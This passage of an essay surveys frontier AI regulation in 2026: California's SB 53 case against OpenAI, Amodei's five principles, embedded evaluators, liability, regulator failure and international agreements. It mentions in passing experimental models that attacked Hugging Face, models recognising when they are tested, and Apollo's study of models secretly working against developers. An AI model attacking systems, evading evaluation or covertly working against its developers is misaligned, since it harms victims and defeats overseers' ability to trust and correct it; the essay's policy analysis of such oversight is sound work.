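The complaint cites laws on unfair competition and public nuisance that are much older than SB 53. The penalty is $2,500 per violation for each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be $400,000, but it would be much higher if the court counted every person OpenAI had misled. The state is also asking for OpenAI's profits from the alleged violations and for an order to change its practices, which could matter more than any fine.

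OpenAI may also have broken SB 53. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, says the company released new models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the group is right, this is the kind of breach SB 53 exists to punish, and it was possible only because OpenAI had promised the assessments.

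OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It may have changed its mind because, like the free riders who moved to the group with sanctions, it had seen how things went without them. It may also prefer a statute it can help write over a judge's order.

### Amodei's five principles

In his November essay, Amodei outlined a much stronger kind of law, with five parts:

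1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or private organisations they license, would test the models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
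4. Every frontier company would have to observe a waiting period like Anthropic's, but of perhaps 60 to 90 days. An agency could lengthen it.
5. An agency would stop models that reached set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The second principle goes further than an earlier proposal by Amodei, who compared frontier models to aircraft in *Policy on the AI Exponential* and wanted government to have the power to block their release. But the models that attacked Hugging Face were experimental, so a test before release would have come too late. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, observes that the second and fifth principles together come close to a licence to train.

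The fifth principle is the most disputed. In September, Amodei also suggested limiting the computing power companies use for research on capabilities. He now prefers thresholds because, as Parekh explains, they reward companies for making models safer. Lifland would rather limit computing power.

To enforce a threshold, a regulator has to judge both how capable a model is and whether its safeguards are good enough. METR's study of Anthropic suggests how hard this would be. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's best estimate that Anthropic's models had begun to improve 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. If the law had stopped any company whose progress doubled in speed, this evidence would have supported either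 stopping Anthropic or letting it continue.

Counting chips is easier, so a limit on computing power seems better suited to fallible regulators, at least at first. But more efficient methods would gradually weaken the limit, and the regulator would still have to decide which research counts as safety work.

### Examiners inside the company

Embedded evaluators would examine a model's training as it happens, as well as the finished model. They would also check whether the company follows its safety practices, and report incidents. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model miss too much. Much of the risk depends on how a company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which an outsider cannot learn by questioning the model. Models may also recognise when they are being tested.

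Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should have no equity in the company they examine and should not depend on it financially. METR took no payment for its study. Its team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews. That is only about half a year of one person's work to examine one of the largest AI companies. METR had no right to publish what Anthropic redacted, but it was allowed to tell readers that important evidence was missing, and did so.

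The independence of another evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, is more doubtful. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so bad news about AI could hurt its sales. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay them.

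OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. Apollo Research has a team of six there for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the work but thinks it falls well short of the employee-like access that Altman promised.

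Amodei uses banking as a precedent. US regulators keep teams of examiners inside the largest banks, and the banks cannot make them leave. The examiners can demand documents, order changes and, in serious cases, have managers removed.

Even with these powers, examiners can become too comfortable with the people they watch. In 2009, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim why its examiners had not done more before the financial crisis. Beim found that they were too deferential to the banks. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The supervisors had noticed many of the bank's problems but had not made it fix them.

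Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, expects worse from AI evaluators. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges adds that METR is too small and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has.

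The last objection is the most serious. Despite its friendships, METR rejected part of Anthropic's February risk report and doubted part of the August one. But it could not have done either if Anthropic had denied it access. The third principle would remove this weakness by making access compulsory.

Banking also has rules to keep regulators from becoming too close to the banks they supervise. US law bars senior examiners from working for a bank for a year after they supervised it, and regulators rotate the people in charge of examining each bank. Such rules would be harder to apply in AI because so few people have the skills to evaluate it. *Trust but Verify* had thirteen authors. One has since moved to Anthropic and another to the California office that receives incident reports, while one of their advisers has moved to OpenAI. None of these moves is improper, but an evaluator who hopes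 to work for a company next year may hesitate to embarrass it.

### When a company could not pay for the damage

Some people would rather let the courts punish companies after they cause harm. If AI developers had to pay for all the harm they caused, they would have a reason to be careful without any regulator telling them how. Amodei wants companies to remain liable even if they have complied with safety laws, but thinks liability cannot ensure safety by itself. Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

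The main weakness, which the economist Steven Shavell explained in 1986, is that a company cannot lose more than it owns, so it has too little reason to prevent harm that would cost more. David Cutler and Lawrence Summers put the cost of Covid-19 to the United States alone at $16 trillion. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could reduce its chance of causing a disaster that costly by 0.1 percentage points. The precaution would save society $16 billion on average, but it would save the company only $1 billion. If the precaution cost $5 billion, a company that cared only about money would not take it.

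Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has suggested awarding extra damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophic, while the company can still pay. The Hugging Face attack might qualify. Governments could also require insurance, as the United States does for nuclear power stations, to give insurers a reason to inspect their customers. But insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to base prices on, and a developer who sincerely thinks the risk is zero will resent the premium without becoming more careful.

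### Congress in December 2026

In early December 2026, the United States still had no federal law imposing such duties on frontier developers. Congress had many proposals before it, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published their own, according to ARI, an advocacy group. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* mentions a bipartisan bill from the summer that raised the possibility of the government shutting down dangerous AI systems.

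The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) analysed a proposed framework under which a federal agency would have to evaluate each frontier model before release. The agency could not block the model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release it anyway. The institute concludes that the requirement would be only as strong as the agency's staffing.

Bills that have not passed by 3 January 2027 lapse when the new Congress begins. Democrats will then control both houses, and Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation. That legislation would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

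One dispute is whether a federal law should replace state laws. Trump signed an order a year earlier to curb state laws, while Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. Stricter state laws would give the public some protection if the federal regulator failed, though developers might have to follow several sets of rules.

### Regulators who fail

The people who write and enforce these rules may be as selfish, biased or mistaken as the people they regulate. An industry can also capture its regulator, which then serves the industry instead of the public. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei proposed how to regulate it. Amodei may well be sincere, but a leading company could come to believe that the best rules are the ones it can most easily follow.

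Who pays the inspector makes a large difference. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan found that these auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In a two-year experiment, they assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories they audited polluted less.

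This is unusually good evidence for designing rules on the assumption that people will follow their interests. It also suggests an improvement to Amodei's plan, which would let licensed private organisations do the testing. The government should assign these testers to companies and pay them from a levy on the industry. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that with only about five frontier companies, a government-run assessment might be faster and more independent than building a private market.

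Honest mistakes call for different safeguards. Suppose a regulator wrongly approves 10% of dangerous models and wrongly blocks 10% of safe ones. If two such regulators judge independently and either can block a model, only 1% of dangerous models get through, but 19% of safe ones are blocked. Companies would reasonably want a right of appeal. But if the appeal body wrongly releases 10% of the dangerous models that the regulators had blocked, about 11% of dangerous models get through in total, slightly more than with one regulator and no appeal.

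An appeal should therefore be more than another chance to persuade someone. A court could check whether the regulators followed their own procedures and considered the evidence, then send the model back for new tests while the block stays in place. This would delay the company somewhat without undoing the benefit of the second regulator.

Regulators can also be slow. New York's AI office got its first full-time employee in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*), just over three months before the RAISE Act was due to take effect. In November the state's attorney general set up a separate enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

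The law has to specify what happens when a regulator misses a deadline. If five companies each submit a model every month and the regulator can test only four, six models will be untested after half a year. Under the federal framework, the companies could release them anyway. If the law instead kept models off the market until they had been tested, the queue would grow and the companies would have a reason to support a larger budget for the regulator. That seems the better rule for the most dangerous capabilities, but for ordinary products a missed deadline should probably count as approval.

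Political misuse is a more immediate danger. ARI wrote in August 2026 that the Trump administration was regularly blocking the release of frontier models without specifying its criteria. Even if every decision was sensible, a company could not tell whether its model had been blocked for failing a safety test or because the company had displeased the president. Amodei would let the government block releases only for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the others worse. He also wants protection against political favouritism and a defined procedure for decisions. Lifland expects decisions to be disputed however carefully lawmakers write the procedure, but still thinks the government should have the power to block releases, because companies cannot accurately weigh risks to the public against their own benefits.

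A regulator may also be too strict, because people notice the accidents it allows more than the benefits it prevents. Amodei says a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through approval, and fears that the same system will hold back medicines discovered with AI. In Han and colleagues' model, the penalties that reduced dangerous work also suppressed risk-taking that made everyone better off.

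An expiry date forces lawmakers to reconsider a rule that has outlived its purpose, but it can also end a rule that is still useful. A US programme to protect chemical plants from terrorists depended on a law that needed periodic renewal. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to renew it, but one senator objected to passing the renewal quickly, and the programme lapsed. California's SB 53 takes a safer approach. It requires a state agency to review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes, and the law stays in force during these reviews.

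### Rules for rival states

A strict national law may help a less careful country overtake a more careful one. Suppose American developers are 12 months ahead of Chinese developers, and a new law slows the Americans to three-quarters of their former speed. If Chinese developers keep their current pace, the American lead will last four years. If the law slows the Americans to half speed, the lead will last two years. It will last longer if Chinese developers depend on copying American advances, and will end sooner if AI is rapidly accelerating research in China.

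Amodei thinks the American lead is large enough for reasonable precautions, and he supports bills to tighten export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. The objection is much stronger against the many years of slowdown that Lifland thinks necessary, which is why Lifland wants an agreement with China.

One of the agreements Lifland mentions is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft that Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025. The United States and China would lead the agreement. Members would not train any model with more than 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the level at which the RAISE Act applies. They would have to declare any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s and let inspectors monitor it. At typical efficiency, 16 H100s would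 take about five years to reach the training limit, so anyone trying to break it sooner would need to hide many more.

This resembles the Acheson–Lilienthal plan, because an undeclared data centre would be a violation whatever its owner meant to do with it. But better methods could produce a dangerous model with less computing. If efficiency triples every year, a training run of the permitted size can do nine times as much after two years. The draft would therefore also ban some research, which is much harder to inspect than a data centre. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet.

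*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on threats instead. They argue that if any state tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and if necessary by bombing data centres. Knowing this, states would hold back. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

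The threat of attack could restrain a state that does not want to cooperate, which an unenforced agreement could not. But each side would have to recognise a dangerous project in time and avoid attacking a harmless one. If two states each had a 1% chance per month of attacking a harmless project, the chance of at least one such attack within two years would be 38%. An attack on a data centre could also start a war between nuclear powers. Inspections would also make deterrence safer, because a state that can look inside a data centre has less reason to bomb it on a guess.

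A state could also pause first and hope that others follow, as Lifland wants the United States to do. This could work if Chinese leaders also fear superintelligence and are racing mainly because they expect America to race, as in a stag hunt, but it would do little if they want to win regardless of what America does. The Soviet government didn't believe Nixon when he gave up biological weapons, so an American pause would be more convincing if Chinese inspectors could visit the data centres. Even then, the United States would need to decide beforehand how long to wait for China to respond.

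Carlsmith's concern about enforced restraint applies most strongly to an agreement that works. An authority able to find and stop every large training run would need access to data centres worldwide and enough force to overrule governments. If its leaders exempted themselves, they could build superintelligence without competitors. Amodei similarly fears that national governments could use powerful AI to escape the courts and legislatures that limit them.

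Separating these powers would reduce the danger. An international body could be allowed to inspect data centres and publish violations but not to train advanced models itself, while several governments would have to agree before anyone used force. Requiring their agreement would slow enforcement, and any government with a veto could protect its own developers. The Soviet Union's veto in the Security Council created the same problem for Baruch's plan and for the Biological Weapons Convention.
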